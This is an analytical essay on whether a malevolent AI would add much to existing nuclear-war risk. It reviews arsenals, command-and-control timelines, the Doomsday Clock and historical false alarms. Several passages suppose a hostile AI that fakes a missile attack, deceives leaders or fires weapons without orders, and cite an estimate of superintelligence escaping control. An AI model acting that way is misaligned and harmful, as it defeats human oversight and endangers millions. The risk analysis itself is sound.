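# Would a malevolent AI meaningfully raise the risk of nuclear war?

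## What exactly is being compared?

Nuclear war is armed conflict in which at least one side uses nuclear weapons. It has happened once, in August 1945, when the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Nine states now have nuclear weapons. "Malevolent AI" is the popular term for an AI system that can plan and act on its own and pursues aims that nobody gave it and nobody would accept. A newer worry is that such a system might use nuclear weapons, or get people to use them, while pursuing those aims. People who doubt the danger argue that nuclear war is already so likely that a malevolent AI could not make it much likelier.

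### The claim and its parts

The strongest form of the reply is that nuclear war already has plenty of possible causes that don't involve a machine with aims of its own, and a hostile AI would be one more. The world has more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, about 2,000 of them ready to fire at short notice, and the people in charge of them make mistakes, as do the sensors and computers they rely on. In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved its Doomsday Clock, a yearly symbol of how near humanity is to catastrophe, closer to midnight than ever before (*It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, 2026). The year before, nuclear-armed states were involved in fighting in three regions, including 88 hours of it between India and Pakistan. New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no replacement. *Increasing focus on nuclear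 weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that states are relying more on nuclear weapons while the risk of miscalculation grows.

The argument treats three claims as one, but each needs its own evidence. The first is that the existing risk, meaning the chance of nuclear war over a stated period if no hostile AI appears, is high. The second is that a hostile AI would add little to that risk. The third is that the nuclear part of the AI threat therefore matters little.

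The evidence on how high the existing risk is comes from the record of crises and false alarms and from forecasters' estimates. Very little of it bears on how much a hostile AI would add, which depends on what the system would want, what it could reach and whom it could fool. But some of the facts that make the existing risk high could also make the addition large. For example, a leader with only a few minutes to judge an alarm could mistake a false one from a faulty chip for an attack, and the same shortage of time would help an AI that was trying to deceive him.

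Concluding that the nuclear part matters little also requires judging how small an added risk must be before it can be ignored. Even a tenth of a percentage point added to the chance of a war that kills tens of millions amounts to tens of thousands of deaths on average.

### What counts as a hostile AI

A hostile AI is an AI system that acts on its own aims against people's interests. Harm may be the aim itself or only a means to it. An "aim" here is an outcome that the system's behaviour keeps steering toward as circumstances change. A hostile AI need not be conscious, feel hatred or have superhuman intelligence.

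An AI that errs, unlike a malevolent one, can do damage with no aim beyond the task its operators set. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Association, 2026), Daryl Kimball worries mostly about this case: AI tools that shorten the time for human judgment, give commanders a ready-made menu of responses, and sound confident when they are wrong. He also points to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment.

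An AI is also not hostile in this sense when hostile people use it. If a government uses AI to flood an opponent's media with fake videos during a crisis, the hostile intent is the government's. Likewise, if someone sabotages another party's AI, the intent is the saboteur's. In a RAND Corporation study, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn (2018) report that many experts at their workshops feared that an adversary would hack a military AI adviser, poison its training data or manipulate its inputs.

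Existing risk is the chance of war without a hostile AI, so it includes every war that an erring AI or a human saboteur might cause. Much of the literature on AI and nuclear weapons is about those cases. Geist and Lohn mention superintelligence, meaning machines that people could neither comprehend nor control, but set it aside as having little relevance to the future of nuclear warfare because it would "either save or destroy humanity in the process". That was a reasonable way to limit a workshop, but it means we cannot use their study to determine how much risk a hostile AI would add.

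Past false alarms help show how people would react if a hostile AI faked a missile attack, because a false report of incoming missiles looks the same on a screen whether a software fault, a foreign intelligence service or an AI produced it. They can't be used to estimate how often a hostile AI would try to produce one.

### One detonation, a catastrophic war, extinction

"Nuclear war" covers events of very different sizes, and sources that seem to contradict each other on its likelihood are often about different events.

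The smallest nuclear war would involve a single detonation, or a handful. In one scenario from the RAND workshops, Pakistan used short-range nuclear weapons and succeeded in making an invading Indian force withdraw. That would end eighty years without the use of nuclear weapons in war, but could still leave most cities in both countries standing. A far larger war would kill tens of millions. The Forecasting Research Institute, in a 2024 survey of experts, used the term "nuclear catastrophe" for nuclear weapons killing more than 10 million people within five years. To argue that a nuclear war would cause human extinction, one would have to show that indirect effects, such as darkened skies and failed harvests, would leave no survivors anywhere, even in countries that no warhead hits.

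Every catastrophic nuclear war includes a first detonation, so such a war cannot be more likely than a first detonation. Extinction through nuclear war, in turn, cannot be more likely than a catastrophic war. If one person puts the chance of a detonation at several per cent and another puts the chance of extinction at a tiny fraction of one per cent, they may still agree about both risks.

AI's effect on the risk also depends on which outcome is measured. People who have used one nuclear weapon have strong reasons to stop, but a hostile AI that wanted mass death would not. It might therefore add little to the chance of a first detonation but more to the chance that the war continues afterward.

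### Arsenals and deterrence

*World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the SIPRI Yearbook (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft, and between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them Russian or American. The country figures below come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running count that the Federation of American Scientists has since updated to 2026. They are estimates because most of the nine governments publish almost nothing about their arsenals.

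| State | Usable warheads | All warheads, including retired |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 |

The total number of nuclear warheads has fallen from a peak of about 70,300 in 1986, though the number of usable warheads is rising again. Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* puts the Hiroshima bomb at 16 kilotons and today's American warheads at 8 to 475 kilotons, so the largest is about thirty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

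States justify these arsenals by deterrence, which means threatening to retaliate in order to dissuade an opponent from attacking. The threat works only if the weapons behind it would survive the attack. Strategists call the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack second-strike capability. It depends mainly on missile submarines, which are very hard for an enemy to find. When two states both have this capability, neither can strike first without expecting ruin in return. Cold War writers named this condition mutual assured destruction. Geist and Lohn stress that it was a condition, not a strategy, and that both superpowers hoped to escape it.

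Deterrence restrains a leader who is thinking about starting a war, but not one who believes the other side has already started it. Missiles in fixed silos make this problem worse because an attacker knows where they are, so they will survive only if they are launched before the incoming warheads land. Firing in response to a reported attack before it arrives is called launch on warning.

### From sensor to president to crew

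Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. The American version has perhaps 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Only the president can order a US nuclear strike, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, although officers have a duty to refuse an illegal one.

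A missile from Russia takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces what would happen in the meantime. Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. The data go through ground stations to command posts in Colorado, Nebraska and the Pentagon, where early-warning teams judge how confident they are that the attack is real. If they are confident enough, increasingly senior officials join an emergency conference until somebody brings in the president, possibly only minutes after the launch. Ground radars, which work on a different physical principle from the satellites, can detect long-range missiles about 10 minutes into the flight, so the president may decide before the radar data arrive.

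A military aide stays near the president with the "football", a briefcase containing communications equipment and a book of prepared strike plans. To give an order, the president reads out a code from a card, which proves the president's identity but does not unlock any weapons. The command centre in the Pentagon then turns the order into an encrypted message of roughly 150 characters, which it can send within a minute. Launch crews check the message against codes in their own safes. Land-based missiles can fire two minutes after the order arrives, submarines need about 15, and nobody can recall a missile after launch. Five crews control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, but two are enough to launch them, so the other three could not prevent a launch by refusing.

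That leaves less than 10 minutes for the decision itself, according to some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, estimates "at best 2-3 minutes" after subtracting the time needed to establish that an attack is under way and to get the missiles out. Both figures apply only if the president wants to fire before the warheads land. He can instead wait, lose many of the land-based missiles and retaliate with submarines. Defenders of the present arrangement also argue that no president is likely to read an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack. That is plausible when tensions are low, but harder to rely on during a war.

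The pressure also depends on who starts the conversation. If a president called the Pentagon unprompted and asked for a nuclear strike, neither the president nor the officers taking the call would face a deadline. Robert Kehler, who used to command American nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that the officers would want to know why they were discussing nuclear weapons at all. The system is fast mainly when it reports an attack, which is one reason false warnings matter so much.

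Russia's arrangements are similar in outline. Blair (2007) described both countries' command and early-warning systems as geared to launch on warning, with a decision process so scripted that it amounted to "going to war by checklist". Russia also revised its nuclear doctrine in 2024 and appears to have widened the circumstances in which it might use nuclear weapons. China has long pledged never to use them first, and it stores the great majority of its warheads separately from their launchers, so there are many more steps between an alarm and a launch. That difference may be shrinking. Kristensen and Korda report that the US Defense Department believes China is developing the ability to launch on warning, with satellites that can detect an incoming missile within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three to four minutes.

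This chain can fail in different ways. Accidental use is a weapon going off without orders. Inadvertent use is a launch that a leader orders in the false belief that an attack is under way. Deliberate use is a launch ordered on a correct picture of events. Knight-Boyle rates the chance of an American launch without a presidential order as extremely low, because of locks, codes and rules that require several people to act together, but finds much less protection against a president who has misunderstood the situation. Dumbacher likewise considers a miscalculated launch arguably a higher risk today than a massive surprise attack. In this literature, however, "miscalculation" sometimes means a false alarm and sometimes means that a leader sees the facts correctly but misjudges how the enemy will respond. The second kind belongs under deliberate use.

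A hostile AI could in principle work through any of these failures. It could try to fire weapons itself without anyone's order, fake an attack, or help bring about a real crisis in which leaders knowingly choose to fire. Safeguards against one of these routes may offer no protection against another.

### Two ways to measure "more"

Added risk is the chance of nuclear war when a hostile AI is possible minus the existing risk, in percentage points. Relative risk is the chance of war given some event, such as the appearance of a hostile AI, divided by the chance estimated without knowing whether the event has occurred. The two measures can make the same danger look very different.

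Suppose a cellar has a 2% chance of flooding in a normal year (the numbers are invented). If the water main in the street bursts, the chance rises to 50%, a relative risk of 25. But the main bursts only once in 500 years, so it adds about a tenth of a percentage point to the average yearly chance of a flood. A very wet winter only doubles the chance, but it happens one year in three, so it adds about two-thirds of a percentage point. The owner should worry more about wet winters unless he has evidence that the main has burst.

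The sceptic's claim is about added risk, which depends on how likely a hostile AI is to appear. Someone who thinks that such a system will almost certainly never exist can accept a huge relative risk and still call the added risk tiny. A high existing risk also helps the sceptic, because it limits how large the relative risk can be. If the chance of war over some period were already 50%, no event could more than double it. If the existing risk were 1%, the limit would be close to a hundredfold.

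## What does the Doomsday Clock say about nuclear risk?

People who think nuclear war is already very likely often cite the Doomsday Clock, which has stood at 85 seconds to midnight since 27 January 2026. Midnight represents a human-made global catastrophe. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists sets the clock, and its method determines whether the setting actually measures how close that catastrophe is.

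### How the board chooses a setting

Scientists who had worked on the first atomic bombs helped found the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945. The artist Martyl Langsdorf designed its cover when it changed from a newsletter to a magazine in 1947. CNN (2018) reports that she first considered the letter U, for uranium, but chose a clock after hearing the scientists discuss how urgent the danger was. She set the hands at seven minutes to midnight because "it suited my eye", according to the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*. Every later setting moves the hands forward or back from a starting point she chose for its look.

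Rachel Bronson, a former chief executive of the Bulletin, told The Walrus that the editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, at first moved the clock's hands at his own discretion after talking to advisers. After he died in 1973, a board took over. It has existed in its present form, the Science and Security Board, since 2008. Its members are specialists in nuclear risk, climate change and new technologies, and they consult a second board that includes eight Nobel laureates. According to CNN, the board meets in June and November and sets the clock the following January.

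Daniel Holz, the University of Chicago astrophysicist who chairs the board, described its work in an interview on *Doom Debates*, a show mostly about extinction by AI (Shapira, 2026). Small groups write papers on their own subjects and present them to the rest. The whole board then discusses whether the past year made things better or worse until it agrees on a number. "There's no math involved," Holz said. He would like to use some, and has begun writing an equation that combines the different dangers. So far he has found that the answer changes radically if he assumes that one danger makes another even slightly worse.

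### The settings since 1947

| Year | Time to midnight | Main reasons the Bulletin gave |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | None (the first cover) |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | American and Soviet tests of hydrogen bombs |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | A treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | The end of the Cold War and deep cuts in arsenals |
| 1998 | 9 minutes | Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests |
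| 2015 | 3 minutes | Climate change, new weapons programmes, large arsenals |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | Nuclear war and climate change, made worse by information warfare |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | Mainly the war in Ukraine |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | Leaders' failure to change course |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | Aggressive major powers and collapsing cooperation |

The 1991 move was the largest up to then, and the board did not agree on it easily. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A new era* (2023), a reprint of that year's editorial, explains that the Clock's designers had given it a 15-minute range because nobody expected to need more in their lifetimes. The move put the hand at 17 minutes to midnight, which was off the scale. The board has since switched from minutes to seconds because so little room is left before midnight.

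The next Doomsday Clock announcement should come in January 2027, according to Talker News' *Will the Doomsday Clock tick closer to midnight in 2027?* (2026). The web page of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *November 2026* issue still shows the clock at 85 seconds to midnight.

### Seconds and probabilities

The Bulletin gives no rule for converting the Doomsday Clock's minutes or seconds into a probability, and the obvious conversions give nonsense. If the probability of catastrophe were the share of the dial the hand has covered, 85 seconds to midnight would mean 99.8% on an ordinary 12-hour dial and about 91% on the Clock's original 15-minute scale. On the 15-minute scale, the 1991 setting would give a probability below zero. The sizes of the moves aren't comparable either. The board moved the hand seven minutes in 1991 and one second in 2025, and it asked readers to take the one-second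 move as a sign of extreme danger.

A probability also needs a defined event and time period, and the Clock has no time period. Holz defines the event as the end of civilisation, in which some people may survive, but without electricity, phones or working governments. That would be far worse than a single nuclear detonation, and worse than many wars that would kill millions. It could also happen without nuclear weapons.

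Holz told Shapira that he personally put the chance of civilisation ending from any cause, over something like a century, at 30% or 40%, perhaps as high as 50%. He would be shocked if the true figure were under 20%, and he did not think it was 99%. He gave these figures in conversation, and the board has not adopted them. Still, he chairs the board that set the clock at 85 seconds to midnight, and he does not think that catastrophe of any kind is close to certain, let alone nuclear war. So the clock's setting can't show that nuclear war is nearly certain, and a sceptic who needs the existing risk to be that high needs other evidence.

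His answers also show how much work a proper conversion would take. A 40% risk spread evenly over a hundred years is about 0.5% a year. Later in the interview, Shapira suggested 1% a year for nuclear risk alone, which compounds to about 63% over a century, and Holz called that very optimistic. Either he expects civilisation to survive a substantial share of nuclear wars, or his two answers are inconsistent.

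Some defenders of the Doomsday Clock are glad that it doesn't give probabilities. *Climate change has kept the Doomsday Clock ticking* (Armstrong, 2015) argues that such estimates are extremely hard to make and would only start arguments. An Oxford researcher writing for The Conversation (2015) still made one, using the seven decades without a nuclear war to calculate a 1.4% chance per year, with a plausible range of 0.036% to 5.1%. The researcher warned readers not to trust the figure because at least one of the assumptions behind it was probably wrong, and suggested simply calling the risk "unacceptably high". That description may be enough for a campaign against nuclear weapons, but it doesn't help determine whether AI would add much to the risk.

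### The Cuban missile crisis and the wider agenda

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The Clock stood at seven minutes to midnight before the crisis and stayed there throughout. The next year the Bulletin moved it back to 12 minutes to midnight.

The Bulletin has a reasonable explanation for this apparent failure. Bronson told The Brussels Times, in *'Real and palpable fear'*, that by the time her predecessors met to discuss the Clock, the crisis had frightened both governments into serious arms control talks. Even the science writer Tom Chivers, a harsh critic, accepts part of this explanation. Chivers (2020) points out that the crisis began and ended within days, and that its most dangerous moment became public only many years later.

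Moving the Clock back in 1963 was probably right if it is meant to show where policy is heading. But a Clock that tracks policy leaves out a large part of what makes nuclear war likely. Much of the danger may fall within a few days of crisis or a few minutes of false alarm, and a board that meets twice a year can react only afterwards, if it ever finds out. It does react to some incidents, and the Bulletin's reasons for moving the hand closer in 1995 included a Russian false alarm over a scientific rocket. Even so, the setting is a poor guide to how safe any particular day is.

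Clock settings are also hard to compare across decades because the board has changed what it counts. Benedict of the Bulletin told Hanes of History.com that the board added climate change, nuclear energy and new technologies such as synthetic biology in 2007. Bioterrorism and AI followed in 2015, according to The New York Review of Books. Climate policy has moved the hand in both directions. For example, the Bulletin gave a UN climate conference in Copenhagen as one reason for moving it back in 2010. Concerns other than nuclear war appeared even before 2007, as in the 1980 announcement, which mentioned crises of resources and a drift toward disaster in nearly every area of social life. So although the 2026 setting is the closest to midnight so far, it doesn't establish that the nuclear danger by itself is greater than ever.

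### A warning or a forecast?

When the Doomsday Clock moved to 100 seconds to midnight in 2020, Chivers wrote, "This is PR." He found it absurd that the board considered that year more dangerous than 1953, when both superpowers had just tested hydrogen bombs. In his view, a war between them would have killed billions, compared with tens of millions in a war that began with North Korea. He also worried that people would mistake the atomic scientists' number for a measurement, and that it would scare people who were already frightened enough. His comparison has been weaker in one respect since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, because he had taken comfort from the absence of two huge, hostile powers facing each other with large arsenals.

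*The Doomsday Clock Is Running on Politics, Not Science* (The American Spectator, 2026) accuses the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists of pushing a progressive agenda. The charge has some basis, since the Bulletin's *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026) calls on Congress to "repudiate President Trump's war on renewable energy", which has little to do with nuclear weapons. But the board's politics don't show that its assessment of nuclear risk is wrong.

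The Bulletin usually responds to doubts about the Clock by calling it a warning. When a journalist asked in 2015 why anyone should believe it after 68 years without a catastrophe, members of the panel said they were "not in the business of forecasting". In UChicago News's *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026), Alexandra Bell, who now runs the Bulletin, described the Clock as "a metaphor for the amount of danger that we're in" and a call to action. As early as 1949, after the first Soviet test, the Bulletin told Americans that it was not predicting bombs within a month or a year.

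Outside defenders make similar points. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, noted that little data exists on events that are rare or have never happened, and valued the Clock because it draws on solid scientific and political analysis. An article from The Conversation (2024) argued that the Clock cannot replace proper risk assessment by governments but should inspire it.

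Calling the Clock a metaphor answers the complaint that midnight never comes, but it is a weaker defence of the Bulletin's claim that today is more dangerous than the Cold War. Holz told Shapira that this is the most dangerous moment in the Clock's history, and the board has said in its announcements that the "probability of global catastrophe is very high". Both statements are about the size of a risk, so they need evidence even if the Clock is a metaphor.

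Holz does argue for them. He says that three large nuclear powers cannot each have parity with the other two combined, that the treaties are gone, and that the public has stopped worrying, which he thinks makes a blunder more likely. Each argument can be judged without the Clock. The setting adds that a group of well-informed people thinks the past year made matters worse, which is some evidence about the direction of the existing risk but almost none about its size.

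### AI among the reasons for 85 seconds

The 2026 statement blames a "failure of leadership". It argues that Russia, China, the United States and others have become more aggressive and nationalistic, and that the cooperation needed against every large threat is breaking down. It also warns of record carbon dioxide levels and the possible creation of "mirror" bacteria, laboratory organisms that natural defences might not stop.

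The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sliding further down a slippery nuclear slope* (2026) sets out the nuclear reasons for the clock's setting. Apart from the three wars and the end of New START, it lists Russian drones entering NATO countries, talk in South Korea and Japan of acquiring nuclear weapons, and more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched Iranian uranium whose whereabouts are unclear. It also criticises Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence, for spurring the arms race, and reports that nuclear adversaries have almost no communication about avoiding war. It mentions AI only in passing. This slightly supports the sceptic, because the board was able to make a long case for nuclear danger from human decisions alone.

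The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists discusses AI mainly in a separate passage, *Disruptive technologies* (2026). There the board worries about language models that make things up, and about fake videos and disinformation that make it harder to deal with threats such as nuclear war. It also discusses nuclear command and control, where the head of US Strategic Command had said that a human would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, but that AI might become part of the systems that advise that human. The board answers that relying too heavily on software nobody can inspect could be a serious danger even if a human makes the final decision.

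All of these cases involve AI making errors or people misusing it, so they are part of the existing risk. Neither passage mentions an AI with its own aims. Shapira pressed Holz on the omission, and Holz replied that the board discusses the problem, which is "definitely one of the reasons" for its growing concern about AI. He personally put the chance that a superintelligent AI escapes human control by 2050 at 10% to 20%.

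So the 85 seconds already include some worry about hostile AI, along with worry about AI disasters that involve no nuclear weapons, such as new pathogens. The board publishes no breakdown, so nobody can separate out the AI part. A sceptic who uses the Clock as the measure of existing risk, and then argues that a hostile AI would add little to it, has counted some of the risk from hostile AI in the baseline. Using a setting from before 2015, when AI was not yet on the list, wouldn't solve this, because the arsenals, treaties and wars behind those settings were different.

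Holz himself raised the difficulty of separating the causes, asking Shapira whether a nuclear war started by an AI inside a command system would be a nuclear catastrophe or an AI catastrophe. For climate change, he suggested comparing the danger in a world with it and a world without it. The same method would answer the question about hostile AI, but it requires one Clock setting with hostile AI and another without it, and the board publishes only a single setting.

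## How much of the existing risk comes from error?

People who think nuclear war is already likely often point to the times when it nearly began by mistake. Error must make up a large part of the existing risk if luck alone prevented those wars. It matters less if safeguards mostly prevented them, and the sceptic then needs another reason to think the existing risk is high. The evidence has improved because governments have declassified many of the documents and several of the participants have spoken about what happened.

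### The submarine B-59, 1962

On 1 October 1962, four Soviet diesel submarines left the Kola Bay in the Arctic for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear-armed torpedo. On 27 October, the most dangerous day of the missile crisis, American ships and aircraft were pursuing one of them, B-59. That night its batteries ran out and it had to surface.

The National Security Archive (2022), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, has collected the submariners' later accounts. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed the conning tower into blinding searchlights. Aircraft were passing 20 or 30 metres overhead and firing their cannons, and there were explosions in the water. The US Navy was using practice depth charges to signal the submarine to surface, but Savitsky seems to have concluded that war had begun. According to Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines,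 Savitsky ordered an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky couldn't get below quickly. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was still on the tower. He saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and called Savitsky back, and the order to prepare the torpedo never reached the torpedo officer.

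Much of this is uncertain. Ketov was not aboard. In his only known public account, from 1997, Arkhipov leaves out his own part and just says that after a couple of minutes "it became clear" that the aircraft had fired past the boat. Vadim Orlov, who ran B-59's radio-intercept team, gives a different sequence in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002). There, Savitsky shouts that they will sink the Americans, masters his anger, consults Arkhipov and a political officer, and only then decides to surface. The captain's authority is also unclear. Lewis and Aghlani write in *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (2016) that all four submarines had authority to launch without asking Moscow, but the Russian documents that might settle the details are still secret.

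### Test data and a 46-cent chip, 1979–80

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, wrongly showed 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, although the president was not on board.

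NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data appeared on the live display. The false data ran for three minutes, and NORAD took eight to become confident that no attack was under way, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. That is about half the flight time of a missile fired from a submarine near the coast. The alarm ended because the radars and satellites showed nothing.

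NORAD could not reproduce the failure, and its commander did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Most retellings blame a technician who loaded a training tape by mistake, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but had not received the money.

The next serious alarm came at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980. Hart and Goldwater (1980) reconstructed it for the Senate Armed Services Committee in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. To check that its lines were open, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip failed and began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's officers saw nothing wrong because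 they had no display of outgoing messages.

Strategic Air Command's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. The duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The screen cleared, and after a while it showed land-based missiles. Then the Pentagon's screen began showing submarine-launched missiles. Within minutes every command post had decided that the data were false, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the screens at different posts showed different attacks. A command aircraft in the Pacific still took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat. Three days later NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The fault recurred, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

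A famous story about these alarms may have the wrong date. William Odom, a military assistant, telephoned President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to say that about 250 Soviet missiles were coming, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski believed that Carter would have three to seven minutes to decide how to respond. He didn't wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. He was a minute from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account, which follows the memoirs of Robert Gates, dates the calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980. June looks more likely, since an alarm did begin shortly before three that morning, and 2,200 is the kind of number that a chip turning zeros into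 twos would produce.

### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the early-warning bunker south of Moscow. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, stress that the false alarm came at a bad moment, when the United States was preparing to put new missiles in Europe and NATO was organising a military exercise.

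Petrov reported the alarm as false. According to Physics Today, his main reason was that a real American attack would have been a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and the ground radars, which were more reliable but would have picked up the missiles some minutes later, showed nothing.

Petrov could contradict the computer's alarm but could not stop it, because the computer sent it up the chain of command automatically. At least three levels of command stood between his bunker and a decision, and each could have recognised the mistake, so the popular story that he prevented a nuclear war single-handed overstates his role. If none of them had recognised it, the next step would probably have been a preliminary command, which Chatham House, a British think tank, describes as unlocking the command chain so that it was ready for a launch order.

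Specialists disagree about what would have happened then. Some hold that Soviet forces were built to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards, so nobody would have fired before nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, whatever the satellites showed. Blair describes both countries as geared to launch on warning, which implies a much shorter path to war, though he was writing in 2007 about a later period. If the first view is right, a launch would still have been several steps away even if Petrov had confirmed the alarm. He could not have known that, and he made the right call under great pressure.

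### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews mistook a research rocket for a possible American missile, although no equipment had failed. Norwegian and American scientists had launched the large rocket from Andøya, off Norway's northwest coast, to study the northern lights. It climbed to 1,453 kilometres, and according to the US military's European Command, its path crossed the corridor from the American missile silos in North Dakota to Moscow.

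President Boris Yeltsin opened his nuclear briefcase and followed the rocket's path with his military commanders. They concluded it was heading away from Russia, and it fell into the sea near Spitsbergen 24 minutes after launch, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Yeltsin told the press the next day that he had used his "little black case" for the first time.

Accounts of how dangerous this was differ widely. Russia Matters, which collected Western and Russian versions, quotes one American expert who wrote that a global nuclear war almost started by mistake. It also reports that Pavel Podvig, who co-wrote the article on Petrov, thinks the danger has been seriously exaggerated. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told Congress that the incident had caused something short of a full strategic alert, in testimony quoted by the Nuclear Museum. Yeltsin's announcement proves that a false alarm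 can reach a head of state, but not that he considered firing. He boasted of his briefcase to reporters the next day, so he was probably not badly frightened.

### What stopped each one

| Incident | Evidence that contradicted the alarm | Political setting | Did it look like a real attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-59, 1962 | An officer saw that the Americans were signalling | Worst day of the crisis | Yes, with gunfire and explosions |
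| NORAD test data, 1979 | Radars and satellites showed nothing | Strained, no crisis | Yes, the software simulated one |
| Faulty chip, 1980 | Sensors showed nothing, screens disagreed | Tense after the invasion of Afghanistan | No, the numbers were random |
| Petrov, 1983 | Ground radars showed nothing | Very tense | No, only five missiles |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Tracking showed it flying away | Calm | Partly, a single real rocket |

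A calm political setting helped in 1995 and perhaps in 1979. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* credits low tension for some of the early scepticism in 1979, although the National Security Archive describes relations at the time as already difficult. Calm can't explain the other three cases. An implausible attack pattern helped in 1980 and 1983, but not in 1979, when the data came from a program written to resemble an attack. (Anyone faking an attack on purpose would presumably aim for the same realism.)

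In all five cases, somebody obtained evidence from a source other than the one that raised the alarm, and believed it. American designers had planned for such checks by using both satellites and radars, since one natural phenomenon is unlikely to cause a false alarm in both. But the check takes time, and the second sensor can be the one that is wrong. On 3 October 1979, a radar misidentified a falling piece of an old rocket as a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. Odom took that call too, at four in the morning. He told Brzezinski that it had made him wonder how to use the "remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

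The same autumn, Odom argued against a new launch-on-warning option in the American war plan. In a memorandum published by the National Security Archive (2019), he wrote that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that the missiles were under attack. Contrary evidence ended every one of these alarms, and a plan to fire quickly removes the time for such evidence to arrive.

### Luck or layers of safety?

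*Too Close for Comfort*, a Chatham House report by Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014), argues that the world has been lucky to avoid nuclear war, and disputes the common belief that the decades without one vindicate deterrence. It lists 13 cases of near nuclear use since 1962. The Taipei Times (2014) quotes its finding that individuals, "often in disobedience of protocol and political guidance", had several times prevented disaster.

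The five cases above show little disobedience. Petrov contradicted a computer, but he did it by reporting to his superiors, which was his job. Arkhipov was a senior officer giving advice. The American controllers in 1980 mostly followed their procedures, and the procedures worked. The argument for luck is stronger when it concerns circumstances, such as a blocked stairway in 1962, or five missiles on the screen in 1983 rather than five hundred.

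According to the National Security Archive's summary, Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have gone worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time, or if a political crisis had put officers on edge. He treats the alarms as "normal accidents", failures to be expected in any system with many tightly connected parts. He also thinks officials learn too little from them, because they blame a chip or a technician and persuade themselves that the system as a whole is foolproof. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, complained of "complacency" about false alerts in 1979, seven months before NORAD had three more.

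Hart and Goldwater saw the same events as a success. The machines produced false information, but trained people recognised it, and in the senators' view the United States was never close to starting a nuclear war. Their evidence was that American officers held 147 conferences in 1979 and the first half of 1980 to evaluate signals of a possible threat to North America, and only four alarms reached the next stage, which involves the most senior officers. No alarm had ever reached the last stage, which involves the president. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, told Carter that more false alerts were likely but that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irreversible step.

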